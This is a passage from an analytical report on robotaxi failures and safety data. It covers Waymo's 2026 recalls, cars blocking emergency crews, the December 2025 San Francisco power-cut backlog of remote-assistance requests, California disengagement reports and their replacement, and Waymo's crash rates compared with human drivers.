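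On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes and a separate recall over police hand signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles, Rivers reports, and includes the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November, and the cars stayed off freeways in the meantime.

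Waymo said that the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called them recurring, which fits the record better, since Waymo's cars had made at least 24 such entries in seven months, three of them days after an update meant to reduce them. The lack of injuries is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show how often one would end with a car hitting a worker.

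### Missed, ranked too low or answered too weakly

Waymo's descriptions point to different faults in cases that look alike from the roadside.

| Case | What went wrong | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | Detection or response; Waymo doesn't separate them | Software updates | In all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| Flood water | The software detected the water, but the car only slowed | Limits on where and when the cars drive | In development when Waymo filed |
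| Phoenix ramps | The software missed the closure signs | Limits on freeway driving | In all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| Bay Area cones in May | The software missed the work zone or ranked other hazards above it | Limits on freeway driving | In all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed lanes in autumn | The software recognised the closures badly and the car did not avoid them | An update, then no driverless freeway trips | In development in late November 2026 |

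If the software misses a closure, the fault probably lies in learned perception. Engineers can add training examples or supply the information another way, such as with a list of planned roadworks.

A wrong ranking is harder to repair, because each priority can be right in some situations. A strict ban on crossing cones would keep the car in the path of a skidding lorry. If the priority of cones is raised only a little, the car will still cross them in some cases. Outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer set the ranking or the planner learned it from recordings of drivers, who often swerve around hazards but rarely meet one beside a closed lane. Waymo's school bus recall also involved a ranking, between staying stopped and clearing the way for the bus.

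If the software responds too weakly, as it did to the flood, it may need only a lower threshold for stopping. That would cause more needless stops, which carry some risk on a 40 mph road.

Hand-written safety checks give limited protection in most of these cases. A collision check will not rule out an empty lane behind a row of cones, and it may not rule out a flat sheet of water. Entering the closed lane is illegal, but a check can apply that law only if the software has recognised the closure.

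These situations are also more common than the term "edge case" suggests. Road crews often close freeway lanes, and Waymo's own dataset of rare scenes includes construction. These failures fit Woods's point that a system can fail at fairly common events that its designers pictured wrongly. Waymo's designers had evidently considered work zones, but they seem to have underestimated how varied the markings would be, or how often a closure would coincide with another reason to change lanes.

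### Better software or a narrower domain

Waymo used two kinds of remedy, better software and a narrower operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars may drive. A simple formula shows how they differ:

expected entries = closures encountered × chance of entering each one

If a fleet encounters 1,000 closed freeway lanes a month and enters one in every 100, it enters ten a month. Software that cuts the chance to one in 500 reduces this to two. Taking the cars off freeways reduces it to zero because they no longer encounter the closures, but it doesn't make the software any better at handling them. If the cars go back with the same software, they will again enter ten closed lanes a month.

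Restricting where the cars drive is still a sound safety measure, largely because it doesn't require knowing why the software failed. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the event, while a software remedy was still in development more than two weeks later. The danger also justifies a broad restriction. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second and needs about 60 metres to stop even with hard braking, and the people in a work zone may be on foot with their backs to the traffic. The main drawback is slower trips.

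A regulator can also apply this remedy. In California the ODD is part of the permit, and the DMV approved an expansion of Waymo's ODD in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The DMV could therefore remove freeways from the ODD without first finding out which part of the software was at fault.

A restriction works better if the car can identify where it applies. Freeways are fixed on the map, so they are easy to avoid. Flooded roads can't be mapped in advance, so avoiding them depends on forecasts and on someone having marked the low-lying places. Restricting driving on flooded roads removes much less service than banning freeways, but it misses more of the cases it is meant to prevent.

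Narrowing the domain can also move some risk elsewhere. Trips that used the freeway now use city streets, which have more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and generally more crashes per mile. Crews also put cones on city streets, where traffic is slower. If the software misreads cones, the freeway ban removes the most dangerous cases but leaves the others.

The hardest decision is when to let the cars back onto freeways. If the cars pass 3,000 closures without entering one, engineers can be 95% confident that they enter fewer than about one in 1,000. At a rate of 1,000 closures a month, the fleet would need three months to collect that evidence on the road. In June, Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after the first cars received the new software. Simulation and supervised drives could have supplied part of the evidence, but Waymo gave NHTSA no figures for either.

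Potter reports that the DMV now wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and has set no date for a decision. Supervised testing could supply much of that proof if Waymo counts the closures its cars encounter as well as those they enter, and if the specialists let the software respond before taking over.

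## Emergency scenes, police signals and power failures

At a fire or a shooting, hoses may lie across the lanes, tape may replace the painted lines, and a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. A self-driving car that follows the ordinary rules can do the wrong thing there, and even one that stops correctly may be in the way of emergency crews.

### When stopping blocks the road

Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they detect flashing emergency lights. The cars then unlock their doors and lower their windows so that a Waymo representative can talk to an officer, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six Page Playbook for Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026). This works well for a traffic stop, but less well when a fire engine is coming the other way on a narrow street. Pena (2026) reported in *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*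 that Mariano Elias of the San Francisco Fire Department described engines ending up "nose to nose" with a Waymo that had detected the siren and stopped.

A street 9 metres wide with cars parked on both sides has about 5 metres left for traffic. A robotaxi takes up 2 metres, leaving 3, and a fire engine with its mirrors is nearly that wide. The fire engine can get through only if the robotaxi backs up or drives on to a gap, as most human drivers would. A rule to stop for sirens works on a wide street but would block the fire engine here.

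Gestures are also difficult for self-driving cars. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is partly a social behaviour and lists some awkward cases: the car may lose sight of the person directing traffic, that person may not be a police officer, or the detour may lead onto a freeway where the car isn't allowed to drive. It is hard to write rules for such cases, and they are rare in recorded driving.

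### What fire crews and police have recorded

When a self-driving car interferes with a San Francisco fire crew, an officer can write a memo to a deputy chief, who collects the memos and meets with the company. The reporter Cyrus Farivar obtained dozens of these memos through a public records request, and they document at least 68 cases of interference, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*. City officials also publicly described some of the worst events of that period. In January 2023, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses, and in March two Cruise cars drove through caution tape into fallen overhead wires.

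In August 2023 a driverless Cruise car and a fire truck collided, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Cruise said that its car had a green light and had detected the truck, but had trouble predicting the truck's path because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. Cruise's prediction software was a learned model. It may have been trained on too few examples of this behavior, since most recorded vehicles stay on their own side of the road, but Cruise did not give this explanation. California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

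One of the memos suggested that Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance for a pedestrian who died after a human driver hit him. Cruise replied that its cars had not blocked the ambulance, and the fire department later said that its chief had not attributed the death to the cars. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay would probably have made no difference to someone so badly hurt.

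Reports from 2026 are mostly about Waymo, which by then had far more cars on the road. In April, WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* quoted San Francisco's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, as saying that Waymo cars were frequently blocking access to fire stations and that "their default is to freeze". Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said the cars often failed to recognise or respond to officers' hand signals, contrary to what Waymo had told emergency crews.

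First responders have had to drive Waymo robotaxis away themselves in at least six cases, including one at a mass shooting in Austin and one at a California wildfire, according to a TechCrunch investigation summarised in Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026). At the Austin shooting, a Waymo got stuck during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance until police moved it, according to CarPro's *Wacky Waymo Adventures*. In another case, a Waymo remote worker told an emergency dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned everyone around, "but unfortunately our car is not able to turn around", as quoted in The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters*.

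Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all its driverless vehicles after one of them drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke on 20 June 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). A filter that stops the software from braking for exhaust fumes could also let a car drive into smoke, but it isn't public whether such a filter played any part in this incident.

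### What the reports miss

A crew that squeezes past a stopped car has little reason to write a memo, so the memos probably omit many short delays. They rarely include the length of the delay, and a firefighter on the scene can't tell which part of the software failed. Firefighters can report a blocking Waymo by scanning a QR code on it, but Elias said this works only some of the time. Firefighters can also blame a car unfairly in a memo, as Cruise said they did in the ambulance case.

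Elias told Pena in July 2026 that the department had 31 internal documents, fewer than the 68 cases in the earlier memos. This doesn't establish a decline, because one document may cover several cases and the two counts may cover different periods. Rabbitt described the blocking of fire stations as behaviour his department had not seen for a few years, while the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said that things had improved over the last couple of years. Both could be right, because if a fleet triples and each car blocks crews half as often, the crews still see 50% more blockages.

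Encounters that go well leave no record. The blog Live in the Future uses a Waymo figure of 50,000 emergency encounters a week in California. If the cars failed in one of every 10,000, there would be five failures a week, or 260 a year. However, a siren two streets away may count as an encounter, so the failure rate at actual emergency scenes could be much higher than any rate based on this figure.

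### Staying stopped for an officer

In 2019 Waymo released a video of one of its vans stopping at a junction with a dead traffic light and waiting for an officer to wave it through (Leftlane News, *Waymo van successfully navigates intersection with broken traffic light*, 2019). An independent evaluation in 2024 found that Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals (Hawkins, *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, 2024).

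Waymo filed a recall on 19 November 2026 because its cars could stop correctly for an officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. Jiemian's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recall notice, adds that a car entering the junction without permission raises the risk of a crash. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that the Waymo had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view.

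This resembles the school bus fault, in which cars also stopped correctly and then left too soon, and the way Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian its car later dragged. In each case the right decision depended on something that had been true a moment earlier. As with the buses, a test that ends once the car has stopped would miss the fault, and so would one in which the officer stays in plain view. The good results of 2019 and 2024 are therefore compatible with the recall and White's complaints.

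A 12-metre bus passing at 5 metres per second hides an officer from the car for about 2.4 seconds. A simple fix would be for the car to treat the officer's last signal as in force until the officer gives a new one. But if that signal was to stop, and the officer leaves once the traffic light is working again, the car would wait at a green light. A time limit would solve that, provided the car then does something sensible, such as asking a remote assistant.

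Waymo hasn't described its repair in that much detail. It says the cars now respond better to manual commands at junctions. The recall covers 4,488 cars with software older than the release of 17 September 2026, so that release presumably contained the fix. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, which would mean it took 50 days to reach the whole fleet. Wilkins gives the same date for Waymo's update on closed freeway lanes, so one of the two reports may be mistaken. Rivers confirms that Waymo had solved one of the two problems before it filed. It isn't public whether the fault lay in a learned model, a hand-written rule or the connection between them.

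### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo's cars stopped during rides across the city, and videos showed several in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Torres (2025) reported for Bloomberg.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut caused what Waymo calls "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service in the area, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

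Waymo's explanation fits what people saw, since a car waiting for an answer looks the same as a frozen one. It also implies that the cars could still reach the remote staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had considered that the power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, or that the software might have rejected the assistants' suggestions. Waymo's explanation doesn't rule out the second cause for some of the cars.

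But the account can't be checked without knowing how many requests the cars sent, how many assistants were working and how long the cars waited. As a rough test, if the 7,000 crossings took place over five hours, there were about 23 a minute. If the cars had asked for help at one crossing in four and each answer had taken two minutes, about 12 assistants would have been busy at a time. A company with a fleet of this size could plausibly have had that many on duty, so the backlog suggests that too few were available for San Francisco, that answers took much longer than two minutes, or that most of the requests came within a short period. Waymo's word "concentrated" suggests the last.

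### How the queue builds

With the same numbers, a system that works comfortably every day can fail within minutes. Suppose 200 cars are in the area without power and 12 assistants are available, each taking two minutes per request. Together, the assistants can answer six requests a minute.

On a normal day, each car might send one request every four hours. The 200 cars would then send about 0.8 requests a minute, and fewer than two assistants would be busy on average, so the other ten would seem unnecessary.

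When the lights fail, each moving car reaches a dark signal about every five minutes and asks for help at one in four, so it sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the 200 cars would send about nine requests a minute, and the assistants can answer only six. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest send no more than six a minute:

cars still moving = 6 requests a minute × 20 minutes = 120

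The other 80 cars are standing still at any moment, and each request takes 80 / 6, or about 13 minutes, including the two minutes for the answer. The 120 moving cars cross 24 signals a minute, or 7,000 in about five hours. A company could therefore truthfully report thousands of successful crossings while two-fifths of its cars in the area stood waiting, often in a traffic lane.

Waymo could shorten this queue by hiring more assistants or by having its cars ask less often. In the example, it would need 19 assistants to keep up, rather than the 12 on duty. If the cars asked at only one signal in eight, they would send about 4.8 requests a minute, which 12 assistants could handle. Waymo chose to reduce the requests, writing that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Its update tells the cars when there is a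 regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

The real queue was probably worse than in this model, which assumes that each answer frees a car. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in a line before the first, the second still can't move, and the answer may be out of date by the time it can. Wasted answers make the queue longer for everyone. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and warns that they can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. An assistant who treats each car as a separate case can't see which one to move first. Requests from cars in front of a fire station should also get priority, which requires software that includes fire station locations.

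Smith also objects to where the cars waited. Under SAE J3016, a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, is closer to level 3. Smith has pushed for years for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition. A car that pulled to the kerb before sending its question would still wait 13 minutes, but it would block far fewer people.

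### One event, the whole fleet

Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but each usually decides within seconds and without anyone's approval, so one driver's hesitation doesn't lengthen another's. Their mistakes are mostly independent, whereas cars that run the same software and depend on the same group of assistants tend to fail together.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each car gets stuck on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and ten or more get stuck on the same day about once in nine million days. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 cars get stuck at once on one day in 1,000, and none get stuck on the other days. Both cases have the same average, so they can't be distinguished by failures per mile. Tow trucks and police can easily deal with one stuck car a day, but not with 1,000 in an afternoon.

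On 4 July 2026 dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic leaving a fireworks show in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The cause was different from that of the December incident, since the jam trapped human drivers too. But a robotaxi with a flat battery can't move, whatever a remote assistant decides, and has nobody inside to steer while others push it. CarPro also describes dozens of empty Waymo cars circling one street in Atlanta because of a routing problem, which Waymo said it had dealt with.

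Human drivers aren't fully independent either, since bad weather and big events affect all of them at once. Waymo attributes the gridlock that Saturday mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. This is probably true, since most of the cars on the road had human drivers. But the robotaxis seem to have made a bad jam worse while the city was asking residents to stay at home to leave the roads clear for emergency crews.

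Better planners lead to fewer requests for help on ordinary days, so a company can run more cars per assistant. This saves money, but a sudden rise in requests then overwhelms the staff sooner. Here the learned software may well have reduced the failures of individual cars while shifting some of the remaining risk to the support staff, creating a risk of rare but very large failures when they are overwhelmed. The power cut is weak evidence about learned planners, because the confirmation check appears to have been a hand-designed precaution.

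### Training, updates and fees

Waymo has responded to complaints from emergency crews with software changes and training. By December 2025 it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, and it promised to improve its emergency protocols and keep coordinating with the mayor's office.

Training helps only if the procedure works in an emergency. Culver City Police Department's *Training Bulletin 2024-07* (2024) describes how officers in that California city take a Waymo out of autonomous mode. They call the company by phone or with a button on the steering wheel, identify themselves, and ask the representative to authorise manual driving. Officers who phone must also give the car's number plate or location. This is reasonable protection against thieves, but it makes even an officer standing beside the car dependent on remote staff. If the same staff also handle the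 cars' requests, a power cut would delay help for both the cars and the officers.

The software changes also remove a check, because cars that ask less often must judge more junctions by themselves. According to Waymo, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut. A car that has been informed of a regional power cut and treats the dark light as a four-way stop must still notice an officer in the middle of the junction and stay stopped when told to. The recall of November 2026 shows that it could fail to do so. The human check was imperfect too, as the Michigan assistant's wrong answer about a school bus showed.

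Cities have started to ask for more than training. Pena reported that San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan is preparing a law that would charge companies a fee to recover the city's costs when their cars impede an emergency response. Barmann (2026) writes in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie took up the July jam with the state. The San Diego city council called for more safeguards in September (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

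OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders* (2026) reports that NHTSA documented cases of driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire trucks and entering emergency scenes, and demanded urgent fixes. Later in July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and backing up junctions, according to Mission Local's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

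Smith argues that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the development and operation of these cars. Charging companies for each blocked fire engine would shift some of that cost to them, but it wouldn't by itself prepare anyone for the next mass failure. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants, and want local officials to help write them. A company could run a drill in which several hundred cars, real or simulated, request remote assistance within the same ten minutes, and measure how long the last one waits.

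## Disengagement reports

For about a decade, California published counts of how often self-driving software handed over to a human, or a human took over from it, during tests on public roads. Journalists and companies have used these counts to measure progress. *Waymo autonomous vehicles leave Apple in the dust* (Crowe, 2019) quotes a 2019 post in which Waymo wrote that its lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations, including "edge cases". If that inference were sound, the reports would be strong evidence of whether newer software handles rare events better.

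### What companies had to report

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the system detected a failure or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report listing the miles each car drove each month and, for each disengagement, the type of road, who initiated it and a plain description of the facts.

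The phrase about safety let companies decide which takeovers counted. Each company had its own definition, according to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024). Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed.

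According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the reports exclude simulation, tests on private roads or in other states, and systems below Level 3, which need a human to watch the road. They therefore omit Tesla's driver-assistance software. They also omit cars that run under a deployment permit, which commercial service requires.

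The reporting requirement covered driverless tests, but Juliussen (2024) notes in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023* that companies reported few disengagements from them. These cars have no test driver to take over, and they normally stay in autonomous mode when they send a question to a remote assistant. The questions that overwhelmed Waymo's assistants during the December 2025 power cut would probably not have counted as disengagements even if test cars had sent them.

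### The trend from 2015 to 2025

The last annual data cover December 2024 to November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles in California. The table shows miles per disengagement for four companies. The figures up to 2018 come from Automotive Fleet, Crowe and Claims Journal (2018). The 2019 figures come from Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* and Claims Journal (2020). Cruise's 2020 figure comes from The Robot Report. The last two rows come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of Uber and its partner Nuro.

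| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,250 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | about 55 | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 | 283 | – |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | 1,923 | 1,028 |
| 2019 | about 13,200 | 12,221 | about 1,700 | 2,022 |
| 2020 | – | 28,520 | – | – |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 2,044 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | closed | 60,682 | 646 |

Waymo's miles per disengagement rose almost ninefold from 2015 to 2018 but less than twofold from 2018 to 2025. The figure fell in 2021, when Waymo drove more miles than in 2020 but reported 292 disengagements, up from 21. Waymo attributed the increase in disengagements to introducing a new vehicle. A new vehicle may also explain Nuro's fall in 2025, when it was preparing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid.

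Once a company gets a deployment permit, its most mature driving also drops out of the test data. Driverless test miles fell from 3.3 million in 2023 to about 550,000 in 2024, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) and *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's suspension probably explains part of the fall, and Waymo's move to commercial service may explain some of the rest. A company that tests mainly new cars and new areas could report a flat disengagement rate while its commercial fleet improves.

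Some changes in reported disengagement rates are too large to reflect better software. Apple reported one disengagement every 1.1 miles in 2018 and one every 118 miles in 2019, probably because it had changed what it counted as a disengagement.

A low disengagement rate is weak evidence of how a system handles situations that tests rarely produce. In 2022 Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles, or one every 96,000. The next year one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian, a situation its test drivers had probably never encountered.

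### Why the rate cannot rank companies

Suppose two companies use identical software and each drives 200,000 test miles. The software needs a takeover once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 1,000 miles in a busy city centre. The first company does 90% of its driving in the suburbs, and the second does 90% in the city.

| Company and practice | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
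|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 180,000 | 20,000 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 5,263 |
| Second company | 20,000 | 180,000 | 2 + 180 = 182 | 1,099 |
| Second company, cautious drivers | 20,000 | 180,000 | 364 | 549 |
| First company, after simulation | 180,000 | 20,000 | 19 | 10,526 |

The choice of streets alone makes the first company look almost five times better. In the third row, the second company's drivers also make one unnecessary takeover for every necessary one, which doubles the count. In the fourth, the first company simulates its takeovers and drops the half that would have been harmless without a takeover. The two rates now differ by a factor of 19, although both companies use the same software.

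These differences occur in practice. Crowe reports that Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco, while Waymo tested mainly in the Silicon Valley suburbs. He also reports that Kyle Vogt of Cruise considered a minute of testing in the city about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. Khan and colleagues found that human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, and that companies told them to take over if they had any doubt.

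Disengagement reports give the type of road for each disengagement but not the number of miles driven on each type. Readers therefore cannot use them to calculate separate rates for freeways and city streets, or to adjust disengagement rates for road type.

Small counts add further uncertainty. Zoox's rate for 2025 rests on 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000. Even the worst of these rates is better than Waymo's one per 19,234 miles, but the gap could reflect easier routes or different reporting as well as better software. The DMV warns against using the reports to compare companies.

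### The causes that companies give

According to The Robot Report, Waymo gave causes for 63 disengagements in 2017. It attributed 19 to an "unwanted maneuver", 16 to perception, 13 to hardware, 9 to software, 5 to wrong predictions about other road users and 1 to a reckless road user. The largest category describes what the car did without giving the reason.

Khan and colleagues sorted 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 by the driving function that seemed to have failed. An earlier study they summarise, of reports from 2014 to 2018, began with 159,840 disengagements but analysed only 5,731, partly because two companies had described every human takeover as "operator takeover".

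| Stated cause | 2014–2018 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 21% | 21% | 13% |
| Prediction | no separate category | 19% | 31% |
| Planning | 35% | 29% | 8% |
| Control (steering and braking) | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| Localisation (the car's own position and map) | no separate category | 11% | 6% |
| Hardware, software and system faults | 26% | 12% | 24% |
| Other road users and surroundings | 12% | 2% | 1% |

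Planning's share of disengagement reports fell from 29% in 2022 to 8% in 2023, but the drop mostly reflects Apple's reports, so it doesn't show a broad improvement in planners. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Between those years, planning fell from 32% to 8% of Apple's reports and prediction rose from 25% to 60%. By these figures, Apple supplied about 97% of prediction reports in both years. Khan and colleagues also noticed that companies had changed the prompts test drivers use to describe disengagements, so some of the shift may be a change in wording.

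The descriptions contain little detail to sort, since only about 4% were distinct and the rest repeated the same phrases. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a clustering algorithm on almost the same set of 2023 reports and found 1,926 disengagements in which a wrong prediction had led to a poor motion plan. Khan and colleagues put 1,980 of that year's reports under prediction, and these are probably mostly the same events. If they had put Ward's 1,926 under planning instead, planning's share would have risen from 8% to 38%, and prediction's would have fallen to about 1%.

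*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared companies' disengagement reports with crash records from 2015 to 2019 and found that the reports omitted some disengagements that appeared in the crash records. Of the disengagements followed by a crash, 46% were precautionary takeovers by the operator.

### Can the causes separate learned failures from rule-based ones?

The stated causes identify a function, such as planning, but not whether it was learned or rule-based. A perception error in these years probably came from a learned model. But "failure to yield", which accounted for 12% of the reports in 2022, could come from a badly weighted cost function, a learned planner or a checker that overrode a good path.

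The person who describes a disengagement can't see inside the software. If a test car stops behind a double-parked van and the driver takes over, the driver knows that the car didn't move, but not why. The software may have classed the van as queueing traffic, predicted that the van was about to move, or followed a rule against crossing the centre line.

The categories are even less useful for end-to-end models, because these may have no separate prediction module. A company that replaced a modular stack with an end-to-end model might report fewer prediction errors and more planning errors even if its cars drove as before.

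*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the public data can't identify the cause, though a company's own logs could. In the van example, a company would need to report the software version, the objects and forecasts that the planner received, which component chose the path, and whether a hand-written check changed it. Engineers could then replay the scene with the van's true position and status. If the car now drives round the van, perception was at fault. If it still waits, they can check whether the planner proposed waiting or a rule rejected its path round the van. This test is similar to Look's experiment with swapped planners, but it uses real takeovers.

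Even that would show only the cause of each failure. Comparing designs would also require the company to report how many double-parked vans its cars encountered and every takeover, including harmless ones.

### The rule that replaced disengagements

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules end disengagement reporting, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had long complained about the reports and lobbied for their replacement. The DMV's account of the old rule is a little unfair, because it describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine ones, when the old text was narrower.

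The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* now requires test companies to report takeovers in response to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies can no longer use simulation to filter out these takeovers, as Waymo did. Monthly reports must give the time, exact location and cause of each takeover, with the cause sorted into broad categories such as "type of software issue". Companies don't have to name the component that failed or say whether it was learned, though the DMV may request up to 30 seconds of sensor data and the commands that the software issued.

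The word "malfunction" could exclude most failures in edge cases, because these are often functional insufficiencies, as in the Cruise crash, and arguably not malfunctions. Khan and colleagues summarise a study of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 that attributed 69% to insufficiencies and 14% to faults. The definition also covers "degraded" driving, which could be read broadly to include poor choices, but companies will probably interpret this differently, as they did before.

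Other new reports may give more information about rare events. Companies testing self-driving cars must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, along with the type of object that triggered it. One option is "No recognized object", which could reveal when cars brake for things that aren't there.

Companies must also report when a driverless car gets stuck, including how long it stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. This applies to commercial fleets too, and the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets 30 September 2026 as the deadline for their first quarterly reports. Unlike disengagement counts, this data could show whether the burden of handling failures is shifting to support staff and emergency crews.

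The change breaks the historical series because takeovers for system failures are not comparable with disengagements. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, so the public record may also have a gap of several months after November 2025.

### Volunteer records of Tesla interventions

Tesla owners compile the nearest equivalent to disengagement reports for the company's driver-assistance software. On websites such as the FSD Community Tracker, volunteers log their drives and takeovers, and mark the takeovers they consider critical. These records cover a system that California's reports leave out, but the volunteers choose which drives to log and judge for themselves how serious each takeover was.

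Suppose the software needs a critical takeover once every 1,000 miles, and volunteers make 10,000 drives of 10 miles each. About 100 drives will include a critical takeover. If the volunteers log all of those drives but only half of the uneventful ones, the tracker will show 100 takeovers in 50,500 miles, or one every 505 miles. If they instead log every drive but avoid a junction that causes a third of the takeovers, the tracker will show one about every 1,500 miles. The two figures differ threefold, although the software is the same.

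Comparing two software versions removes this bias only if the same people log the same kinds of drives in the same way. That is unlikely after a major update, when owners may seek out the places where the previous version failed, or enthusiasts may receive the new version first. A tracker can still give evidence of a change if it records the software version, which California's form never required, and if the rate changes by much more than a shift in logging habits could explain.

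## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Driverless cars have no test drivers, so there are no takeovers to count, and comparisons with human drivers rely mainly on crashes per mile. Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June, about 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

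### Waymo against the average driver

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
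| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

The intervals were calculated with the exact Poisson method that Waymo names, using crash counts derived from its published totals. The calculation assumes the human rate is known exactly, so Waymo's own intervals may differ slightly. The first row has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

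The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. This table covers crashes with any reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
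| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Secondary crash (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

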